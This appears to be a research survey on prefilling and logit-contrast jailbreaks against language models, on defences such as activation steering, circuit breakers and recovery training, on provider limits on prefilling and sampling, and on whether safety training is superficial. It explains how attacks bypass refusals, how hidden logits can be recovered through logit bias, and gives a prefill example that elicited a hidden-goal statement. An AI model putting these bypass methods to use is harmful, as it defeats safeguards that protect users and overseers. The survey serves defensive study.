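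They then tracked both scores across 572 attacks with a short opening on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the 383 that succeeded, the refusal score fell from 1.57 at the start of the supplied text to 0.72 at the end, while the harm score fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. In the attacks that failed, the refusal score was 1.66 at the end of the supplied text. While the model was writing its own text, the refusal score averaged 0.23 in successful attacks and 1.58 in failed ones.

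This agrees with Kwon's finding that a model can recognise a harmful request and still comply. But it is an almost circular explanation of why prefilling works, because the refusal score measures how strongly the model's state favours words like "sorry", and a model that is already complying is unlikely to produce them.

Changing the score gives better evidence. Before the supplied opening begins, J-Anchor records the refusal scores $z_{a,R,i}$ along several directions $i$, together with the harm score $z_{a,H}$. It sets a target for each direction,

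$$z^{\star}_{i}=\rho\,\max(z_{a,R,i},\,z_{a,H}),$$

where $\rho$ controls the strength. Whenever the current refusal score is below its target, the system adds enough of that direction to the activations to make up the difference. It continues to do this while the model writes, if refusal drops below its original level. A gate leaves the model alone when neither score was high to begin with. Without that gate, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%.

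With 500 supplied tokens, the attack succeeded on at most 2.5% of requests to three of the four models, and on up to 11.5% for Qwen3-8B. When the corrections used random directions instead, the attack still succeeded on 80.5% of requests to Llama and 59.1% to Qwen3.5-4B, so the choice of direction matters for those models. On Gemma 4, random directions worked as well as the real ones, so the result there could come from any sort of disruption.

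The comparison also includes circuit breakers, a training method from 2024. Coalson and Hong describe it as steering the internal states associated with harmful output towards nonsense, so that harmful answers become incoherent, rather than teaching the model to refuse. The table compares the methods, with success rates given as ranges over three benchmarks and refusal rates on XSTest as measured by WildGuard.

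| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, short opening | Llama-3.1-8B, 500 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Qwen3.5-4B, short opening | Qwen3.5-4B, 500 tokens | Qwen3.5-4B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–65% | 88–90% | 7.6% | 64–79% | 83–92% | 6.0% |
| Recovery training | 0.3–1% | 56–66% | 10.0% | 0–0.6% | 4–18% | 9.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 1–1.9% | 0–3.2% | 8.8% | 0–1% | 0.6–4.2% | 9.2% |
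| Any-Depth Alignment, marker only | 1–9.4% | 3–14.5% | 40.8% | 0–0.6% | 0% | 48.0% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, classifier | 0–0.3% | 0–0.3% | 8.4% | 0% | 1–5% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0–3.8% | 0–2.5% | 7.6% | 0–0.3% | 0–1% | 6.4% |

Circuit breakers, the oldest method apart from recovery training, did about as well at 500 tokens as the newest, probably because they act on harmful content wherever it appears. Recovery training instead teaches the model to switch from harmful text to a refusal, and this behaviour has to carry over to longer texts. However, circuit breakers raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusals on OKTest, a second set of harmless requests, from 11.7% to 29.0%, while J-Anchor raised them to 17.0%.

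The refusal rates in the table depend heavily on the judge. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 22% of OKTest according to WildGuard, but 1% according to the second judge. J-Anchor has the lowest or nearly the lowest refusal rate for these two models under WildGuard, but the classifier version of Any-Depth Alignment does slightly better on both under the second judge. The attacks are also narrow, because the short test used one fixed opening for every request. FAR.AI's study used 23 kinds of opening and found large differences between them.

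The researchers also tested J-Anchor against one adaptive attacker, an automated system that leads Qwen3.5-4B towards a harmful request over several turns and adjusts to its replies. With a 500-token opening added at the end of the conversation, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without the defence and 14% with it. The gate never opened in 16 of the 100 defended conversations, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84. An attacker who disguises the request before prefilling therefore has a good chance of getting past the defence. The test did not include openings optimised against J-Anchor.

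### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's own defence does not train on partly written answers, so its results against prefilling show how much a general improvement in refusal helps against that attack. It builds on the observation that many models depend on a single "refusal direction", the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing such a direction from four undefended models raised their rates of harmful answers to between 44% and 93%, depending on the model and the method used to find the direction. Coalson and Hong call this dependence on one direction a fail-open design, because the model complies when that one part fails.

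Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, trains the model to refuse without its usual means of refusing. At each round they find the direction that currently matters most and add it to a list. They then remove every direction on the list from the model's activations $h$,

$$h' = h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$ directions found so far. With those directions blocked, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to find another way of doing it. A second term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. After ten rounds, Llama-3-8B still refused 99% of harmful requests with all ten directions removed.

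For the prefilling test, they supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an answer that agreed to help. Averaged over five models and five prefill lengths, the attack's success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Llama-3-8B accounts for about 17 of those 21.7 points, because its rate stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%. On both Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was at most 5.5%.

This training also protected Llama-3-8B best against prompt attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. Having many ways to refuse evidently does not ensure that a model will refuse once its answer has opened with apparent agreement. This fits Kwon's conclusion that prefilling works mainly through the model's tendency to continue a text. Removing refusal directions during training does not change that tendency. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need training on prefilled answers.

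Prompt attacks, including the three kinds optimised against each defended model, succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 11% against models given recovery training. Llama-2-7B did worst on XSTest, refusing 54% of requests, while the other four models refused 4–24%. The training data included 200 other XSTest questions, so these rates may be lower than they would be on an unfamiliar set. The prefilled openings were fixed and short, so the test did not measure robustness to openings hundreds of tokens long.

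### Moving the decision to a place the developer chooses

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach to Qi's. Since a few tokens determine the course of an answer, their method, ShallowDefend, turns those tokens into an explicit label, comply or refuse, which the model writes before it replies. In one version, reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 when the label matches what the developer already knows about the conversation and the reply isn't empty, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply. A second version uses a judge and also lets the model redirect the user to something safe.

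This training targets attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns. On five sets of such conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90–93% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46% to 88–93% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the attack conversations were scripted, and Ma's team acknowledge that defending against an attacker who adapts to the model remains an open problem.

The training made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10% to 20–22%, and Qwen's from 7% to 17–26%. On a second set of sensitive but harmless requests, Llama's rate rose from 30% to 50–54%, and Qwen's from 16% to 43–57%.

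An attacker who can prefill the answer can write the decision label themselves. When the researchers forced the label to be "comply", the untrained models gave mostly harmful replies, but the trained ones remained much safer. Training had therefore affected the reply as well as the label. The researchers also forced a refusal label and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short openings but gradually became less safe as the openings got longer, while training helped Qwen little. Ma and colleagues exclude attackers who can write in the assistant's turn from the threats they aim to stop, and these results support that exclusion.

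The decision was more robust to sampling. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each of 104 harmful requests under varied decoding settings. In the untrained Llama version, few samples switched to "comply", and about two thirds of those were harmful. The trained models almost never switched.

### Logit contrast and further fine-tuning

A model that recovers from harmful openings can still be useful in a logit-contrast attack. Recovery training leaves the base model unchanged and makes the aligned model differ from it at more token positions, so emulated disalignment has more differences to reverse.

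Suppose that at the fiftieth token of a harmful answer, the base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off to refuse, an ordinary aligned model has a 2% chance, and one with recovery training has a 90% chance. At strength $a=1$, the contrast squares the base model's odds of refusing and divides them by the aligned model's. This leaves a chance of refusal of about one in 20,000 with the ordinary model and about one in nine million with the recovering one. Qi's comparison did not include this attack, so the example only illustrates the formula. In practice, the stronger contrast might also garble the text sooner.

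In weak-to-strong jailbreaking, by contrast, the defended model writes the answer. If the two small guides assign similar probabilities after the opening, the ratio between them is close to 1, and a 90% chance that the defended model refuses stays at about 90%. Recovery training could then stop an attack that gets past the first few tokens. The attacker could respond by giving the small safe guide recovery training too, so that the guides also differ at later positions. The defence that Zhao and colleagues proposed against their own attack barely weakened it.

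Fine-tuning can weaken the effect of recovery training because it changes the same weights. Qi and colleagues found that their model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful data still broke it. Zhang and colleagues found the effect much less durable in Gemma-2-9B. After 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, the refusal rate of a model with recovery training fell from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens. Their classifier still caught more than 99% of the same attacks after 1,000 steps, and about 90% when the fine-tuning data was harmful. The internal signal seems to last longer than the refusal behaviour, but the classifier gives no protection if an attacker runs the model without it.

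A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can limit the damage by controlling the training procedure. Qi's team proposed an objective that multiplies the ordinary training signal at position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}},\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The two models start out identical, so each token's weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight falls, and it falls faster where $\beta_t$ is larger. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 with $\beta_t=2$ and 0.89 with $\beta_t=0.1$. Qi's team used an intermediate value for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

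After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with the ordinary objective and 4.6% with this one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The models still learned harmless tasks nearly as well, except that Llama's arithmetic score fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. Protecting the first five tokens was enough to block most of the attack, which confirms that the first few tokens matter. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid this protection by fine-tuning with the ordinary objective.

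Researchers also use recovery training within broader defences. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) defend open-weight models against abliteration, the editing of weights to remove a refusal direction. One of the four terms in their training objective rewards refusing after a compliant opening, with a new opening drawn for every example at each step. They do not test against harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat that needs its own defences. They also note that circuit breakers, which withstand the removal of a single direction, fail when an attacker removes several.

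## Providers that withdraw control over generation

A company that runs a model on its own servers can defend it without retraining by rejecting requests that prefill the start of the answer, fixing the sampling settings and hiding the token probabilities. Anthropic once recommended prefilling, but its newest Claude models accept neither prefilling nor changes to the sampling settings.

### How Anthropic's interface changed

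An older Anthropic guide for programmers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, suggested prefilling to get answers in a fixed data format, skip introductory remarks and keep the model in character during role-play. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) that attackers could use the same feature to get harmful answers from the hosted Claude models of the time.

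Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the later changes, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* gives the details for Opus 4.7.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Models then available | Users can prefill answers when using tools |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Users can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | No prefilling |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | No changes to temperature, top-p or top-k |
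| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No prefilling |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | No changes to temperature, top-p or top-k |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5, in the smallest line | Prefilling and changed sampling settings can each cause an error |

Anthropic introduced the restrictions with new models, so prefilling disappears from the service as the old ones are retired. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and scheduled Sonnet 4.5's retirement for November 30.

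Anthropic also limits tampering with the model's reasoning. Its interface rejects edited reasoning when a program sends it back to a recent model. With some recent models, a request also fails if the user has changed an earlier message and returns reasoning that the model wrote after it. Fable 5.1 applies this check by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, while Fable 5.2, released in November, applies it to every account. The check makes a real conversation harder to alter, but Anthropic describes it only for requests that include such reasoning, so it may not catch a conversation that the user invented from scratch.

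### The reasons providers give

Anthropic gives no reason for either change in its migration guide. It tells developers to replace prefilling with written instructions or with structured outputs, a feature that guarantees the format of an answer. Structured outputs had left their trial stage a week before Opus 4.6 was released, so developers already had a substitute for one of the main ordinary uses of prefilling. Anthropic recommends prompting in place of sampling settings and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers.

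Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 comes closer to giving a reason. It announces that developers can no longer supply an incomplete answer for the model to continue, then calls this mechanism "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". Preventing misuse may well have been the motive, but Anthropic does not say so. There could also be technical reasons. For example, recent Claude models usually reason before they answer, and there is no obvious place for that reasoning if the user has already written the start of the answer.

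The motive for fixing the sampling settings is even less clear. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that text from Sonnet 4.6, which still lets users change these settings, might lack the company's watermark for AI-generated text if the user had changed them. Fixed settings avoid that problem, but Anthropic does not link the restriction to watermarking, and it introduced the restriction more than six months before the warning.

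An OpenAI engineer wrote in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that OpenAI had no plans to allow prefilling. The engineer would have liked to offer it because it helps developers, but explained that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

Employees of the two companies also discussed prefilling in public while Anthropic still allowed it. In *evhub's Shortform*, Anthropic safety researcher evhub asked readers what the company should do differently. Sanders replied in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies* that it should disable prefilling, as OpenAI had done for safety even though customers valued the feature. Sanders thought all the major providers could plausibly agree to this, and that each provider that kept prefilling made the others more likely to abandon the restriction.

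A reply to Sanders, apparently from somebody at Anthropic, said that the company still allowed prefilling partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to this attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes these as safeguards that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. They check the text itself, whoever wrote its opening, so prefilling does not bypass them as it bypasses a model's own refusal. But they protect only against the kinds of harm that their developer trained them to recognise. Fable 5 rejects prefilling and also has classifiers that check the request and the answer as the model writes it.

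### What other providers accept

In 2026, Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, compared how different services handle prefilling. Amazon's Bedrock rejected it, while Google's Vertex AI accepted it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's Azure accepted it for two OpenAI models. The comparison also lists OpenAI's own interface as blocking prefilling, but the evidence is the forum post rather than a test.

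A service that accepts such a request might still treat the supplied opening as a finished message and start a new turn instead of letting the model continue it, in which case the model chooses its first words again. This may partly explain why attacks on GPT-4o, reached through Azure, succeeded in only 1.4% of 420 attempts, compared with 8.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are a poor measure of prefilling because many of the attempts also used invented earlier turns or disguised requests, some tried to extract hidden instructions instead of harmful content, and Do reports no comparison without prefilling.

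Some companies offer prefilling as an ordinary feature. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many providers, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting prefilling. Anthropic now supports it only on older Claude models.

### Why providers hide token probabilities

Providers had a different reason for narrowing access to token probabilities, which was to protect the model's parameters. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector $h$, which has $d$ numbers, by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

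$$z = Wh.$$

Because $d$ is much smaller than the vocabulary, all the logit vectors the model can produce lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. Anyone who collects enough complete logit vectors can therefore work out $d$ and recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates.

Even if an API shows only the five most likely tokens, users can recover the values of other tokens if they can add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias brings any token into the visible five, and subtracting the bias gives the token's original value. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final projection matrix of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

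The same trick could in principle have supplied the full distribution that emulated disalignment needs, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four new values per request, an attacker would need about 25,000 requests for every token of the answer. Zhou and colleagues saw a trade-off for closed models between revealing token probabilities and preventing misuse.

### What the restrictions achieve

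Rejecting prefilled requests prevents direct prefilling attacks, as long as every service that offers the model rejects them. In Do's test, the service rejected all 420 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 before they reached the model, so the 0% success rate does not show how the model would have continued a harmful opening. Amazon's service likewise blocked every attempt on Llama-3.1-8B, but anyone can download that model and prefill it themselves.

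Users can still send an invented conversation in which the model seems to have already helped with harmful requests. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefilling, and found that Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to it, though less so than other models. It considers this technique less powerful than partial-turn prefilling, where the user writes the start of the current answer. Shallow safety alignment would explain the difference, because after an invented conversation the model still writes the first words of its new answer, where safety training has the most effect.

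Providers that fix the sampling settings can make some openings impossible. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default top-p on all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, and told users how to change it back. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 99.5% and the first token of a compliant answer 0.5%. With top-p at 0.99, only the refusal token can be sampled. At 0.999 the compliant token can be sampled too, and about one answer in 200 begins with it. If the newer models keep the lower default, their users can no longer restore such an opening. But an opening with a probability of 2% would remain possible at either setting, and users can still repeat the request until it appears.

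A fixed configuration is also easier to test. Huang's team searched 49 combinations of settings for the one that worked best on each request, but a tester of a recent Claude model has only one combination to test and can draw every sample from it.

### What they cost

Structured outputs replace prefilling well when a developer needs a particular data format, but they help less when the developer used a few opening words to set a tone or keep a character consistent. The developer can ask for the tone or character in an instruction instead, but the model may not follow it, whereas a prefilled opening is certain to be there.

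Safety researchers outside the company lose more, because testing whether a model recovers from a harmful opening requires supplying that opening. Zhang and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 refused after 100 or 500 harmful tokens, and Wang and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 detected inserted text. Outsiders cannot run either experiment on Opus 4.6 or its successors through the public interface. They can request access to some retired models, including Sonnet 4, through a programme for external researchers, but those results may not apply to current models.

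Anthropic kept prefilling for its own tests of Opus 4.6. Its automated auditor, a model that questions the target model in many invented scenarios, can still write the start of the target's answer, because this helps somewhat in getting the target to describe itself. Anthropic told the model that scores these conversations to discount much of the behaviour that follows a prefill, since the public could not produce it. That makes sense for estimating misuse of the hosted service, but it means the published scores do not show how robust Opus 4.6 is to this kind of prefilling, which would matter if somebody stole the weights. A provider could limit the harm to research from withdrawing prefilling by giving approved outside testers the access that its own auditor has.

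### Releasing base and aligned models together

Developers cannot impose these restrictions on an open-weight model, because the user runs the software that would enforce them. They can only decide whether to release the weights, and cannot take them back afterwards. Zhou and colleagues argue that emulated disalignment should make developers reconsider releasing weights, even for models trained to be safe. They direct this argument against the developers of Llama 2, who had written that open release would benefit society if done safely.

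The attack needs no training, so once a developer has published a capable base model and its aligned version, anyone can distribute a short program that combines them. In their experiments, the combination was more harmful than the base model alone, and stronger safety training mostly made it more harmful still. They argue that safety training, which is supposed to make release acceptable, can therefore make it more dangerous.

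However, the base model already complies with many harmful requests, and Zhou and colleagues call base models strong baselines for producing harmful answers. The aligned model accounts only for the increase above that baseline, and an attacker can get about as large an increase by putting a few harmful examples in the base model's prompt.

Publishing only one of the two models would not solve the problem either. If the developer released only the base model, other users would lose the safer model while attackers kept the more compliant one. If it released only the aligned model, attackers could not contrast it with its base version, but they could still prefill its answers, fine-tune it or, where the vocabularies match, pair it with another family's base model. The argument from Zhou's team is therefore a stronger case against releasing a dangerous model's weights at all than against releasing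 the two versions together. Its strength depends on what knowledge the model contains, which their experiments did not measure, since their judges mainly detected offensive or disallowed text.

Publishing base models also helps safety research. Researchers could measure how far safety training changes a model's predictions at each token only because Meta and Google had published both the base and safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma. Outside auditors also need both versions of a model to amplify what a stage of training added. Zhou and colleagues used published pairs in their experiments, and they suggest using the attack's output as training data for safer models. A developer that withholds the base version makes such work much harder for outsiders, but attackers still have several simpler methods.

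## Whether the attacks show that the base model survives safety training

The success of such simple methods suggests that an aligned model is a base model with a thin layer of refusal on top, and that once an attacker gets past this layer, the model continues text as it learned to in pre-training. This view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the aligned model can still supply whatever the base model knew. The second is that both models assign nearly the same probabilities to what comes next after the same text. The third and boldest is that the aligned model still aims to predict text, and behaves like an assistant only because the text so far calls for one.

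A high attack success rate does not establish any of these claims, because it measures only compliance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that developed emulated disalignment, proposed the best-known version of the view in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align a model.

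"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 requests and answers, most of them from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, without preference training. On 300 test requests, people rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time.

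Only 13 of the training examples in this experiment involved toxic or malicious requests. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The base model was not tested on the same requests, so the result does not show how much those 13 examples contributed to the safe responses.

Chen and colleagues object that such experiments show only that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, not that the much longer training behind commercial models is superficial too. Other critics, including Lambert, argue that if the base model already had the abilities, performance should level off after a little fine-tuning, but on many tasks it keeps improving.

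Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when the program can use a model's weights $\theta$:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}.$$

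The program's length includes any training examples, extra weights or prompt that it needs. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers built short programs for mathematics, translation and instruction following, whose lengths are upper limits on the minimum. Some of these programs performed strongly with only 151 kilobytes.

Getting the best performance out of a pre-trained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs reached the same level. Post-training therefore made it easy to reach performance that pre-training had already made possible. A gigabyte is substantial relative to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

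None of the three tasks was refusal. A short program can also change behaviour completely. For example, an instruction to do the opposite of what the user asks takes only a few words, because the model can already work out what the opposite would be. A low score on this measure shows that the model already had the necessary concepts, but its dispositions may still have changed.

### Redistributing what the model could already do

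A related argument is that training changes how often a model uses its abilities, without creating or deleting any. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe this possibility as amplifying the abilities most relevant to an input and inhibiting others. The formula for the optimal model under preference training with a KL penalty seems to support the idea, because it multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by $e^{r/\beta}$.

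However, reweighting can change a model almost without limit. Suppose the base model gives an answer a probability of one in a trillion, and the answer's reward divided by $\beta$ is 30 higher than that of every other answer. Since $e^{30}$ is about ten trillion, the optimal model would write that answer about 91% of the time. In practice, reinforcement learning would probably never find it, because the model learns from answers it samples. The argument is therefore stronger as a description of how training proceeds than as a limit on what training can produce.

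### Whether models resist alignment

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, go further and argue that models tend to return to their pre-trained behaviour. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. They then derive how further training on a small new dataset changes the model's fit to each older dataset $\mathcal D_i$:

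$$F\propto|\mathcal D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,\mathcal D_i\big).$$

Here $F$ is the same for every dataset, so the fit to a small dataset worsens more. Ji's team compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If a model had 100,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data would change 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data.

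The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and recent data can influence the model more than its size would suggest. The researchers also acknowledge that the result depends on an assumed data distribution, which they did not check.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to undo alignment than to continue it. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. On safety data, the forward loss was 0.3–6% higher for the two Llama-2 models and 3–21% higher for Llama-3-8B.

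This result could occur without any tendency to revert to the pre-trained state. The later version was trained on everything the earlier one learned from, so the earlier one's answers may be easier for it to fit. All the saved versions had also been through some fine-tuning, so the later version returned to an earlier stage of alignment rather than to the base model.

In a second experiment, Ji's team tested for what they call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those pre-trained on more data.

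The test measured how safe the answers were, not how close the model was to its base version. Training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards unsafe answers whether or not it also pulls the model back to its starting point. A fast initial drop would also be expected when a very safe model is trained on examples that it predicts badly. The lower finishing point is harder to explain, and a return to the base model does not explain it, since that should bring all the models to the same point. Perhaps more safety training taught the model to distinguish more sharply between safe and unsafe answers, and the later training then reversed that distinction.

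### What fine-tuning leaves inside the network

Studies of a model's internals can test more directly whether old abilities survive. Jain and colleagues used small artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one task, they took a model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the new letter always appeared a fixed number of times more often than the old one.

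If the difference is three, the model can get every training example right by counting the old letter and adding three. It will then answer "five" for a string with two of the old letter and four of the new one. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper and restored the old ability. A little further training on the original task also restored it. The researchers found support for these results in models trained on simple children's stories, but that setting is still far from safety training on a large model.

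In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

Training barely changed the weights, and it bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The neurons that promoted toxic words remained, but small changes across many earlier neurons shifted the model's activations so that the toxic neurons fired less. When Lee's team multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten to make them easier to trigger, toxicity returned to 0.458.

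The edit made the model as toxic as the original, but it did not restore the base model's predictions on ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 21.7 to 23.3 on Wikipedia articles during the training and stayed there after the edit. An attack that restores compliance could likewise leave many of the aligned model's other probabilities unchanged.

Later work found that the bypassed neurons explain only part of the effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each untrained model to the activity levels they had after training. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity for GPT-2 but only 2.5% for Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, slightly more of which reduced toxicity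 than increased it. Copying the shifts that reduced toxicity reproduced 85–121% of the effect, depending on the model.

The change may be thin in that each weight moves very little, but it is not a separate, removable layer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty spreads the change out, whereas fine-tuning without a penalty allows the more localised wrappers that Jain's team found. Both patterns fit the claim that abilities remain, but neither shows that a model without its refusals would have the base model's probabilities.

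Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and aligned models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed in one name, such as a true and a false claim about which country a city is in. They copied internal activations from the true statement to the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this changed the model's verdict. For Llama, the maps for the base and aligned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The method sets weak effects to zero, which makes high correlations more likely, but the strongest effects were clearly in the same places.

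Copying activations from the base model into the aligned model almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. This suggests that training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model could not use. The result is direct evidence that knowledge remains after training, but the facts tested were simple ones about cities and numbers, which are very different from the technical knowledge that answering a dangerous request might require.

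The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements was similar in the base and aligned models, but the direction associated with refusing was different. The aligned model's refusal direction also worked in the base model, while the base model's had limited effect in the aligned one. Safety training evidently did more than strengthen the base model's existing tendency to refuse.

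### The assistant as a character

A base model can already act as a simple assistant if its prompt looks like a conversation with one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses this to explain what training changes. On this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many people and characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model* likewise describes a user as talking to a character in an AI-generated story, both before and after post-training.

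This explains why prefilling works, without assuming that refusal is a separate layer. An answer that opens with agreement is evidence that the Assistant is complying this time, so the model writes what a complying Assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues also give an example of prefilling that brought out something probably learned in pre-training. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with part of a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that later training encouraged this goal.

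The short opening had brought out an idea from pre-training, but the model then answered the user's question as the Assistant, in its usual helpful manner. Pre-trained associations and trained behaviour can therefore appear in the same answer, though a single example cannot show how common this is.

Marks and colleagues support their account with evidence that models reuse internal representations from pre-training. One study they describe found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, and found it in the base models too. They warn that reused representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

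### Why attack success fits more than one explanation

In published examples, prefilled models usually still write like an assistant, and Llama-2's harmful answers in the early priming experiments even contained apologetic phrases. If prefilling fully restored the base model, the answers should sometimes read like a web page, an exam paper or a forum thread. The examples therefore count against a complete return to the base model. They don't count against the two models having similar next-token probabilities once an answer has begun, because a base model given the start of an assistant's answer would probably continue in the same style.

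A model with entirely new dispositions might also comply after prefilling if it had learned to stay consistent with its own text. Any useful assistant needs some of this consistency to finish an argument or a computer program. Flawed openings also cause mistakes in mathematics, which suggests that the habit is general. Suppose a high success rate is 95% likely if the base model survives, and 85% likely if the model has new dispositions and a habit of consistency. Observing a high rate would move even odds only to about 1.1 to 1 in favour of the surviving base model.

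Safety training also affects more than the opening of an answer. Qi and colleagues did not find that the divergence between the two models vanishes late in a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs of harm in the activations at that stage and could often trigger a refusal. The aligned model can therefore still link harmful text to refusal long after the opening, although it mostly fails to do so in an ordinary answer.

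### What each attack supports

The table shows how far each attack supports the claims about knowledge and conditional probabilities.

| Attack | The aligned model's knowledge remains | Its conditional probabilities remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Yes, if the answers are correct and the opening did not supply the content | Partly, because aligned and base models react similarly to an opening |
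| Repeated sampling | Yes, if the answers are correct | Weakly, because harmful answers are still likely enough to find |
| Emulated disalignment | No evidence, because the base model can supply the content | No evidence, because the attacker supplies the base model's probabilities |
| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | Partly, because large targets gave more harmful answers than the small guide | Weakly, because the guides change the probabilities at every token |

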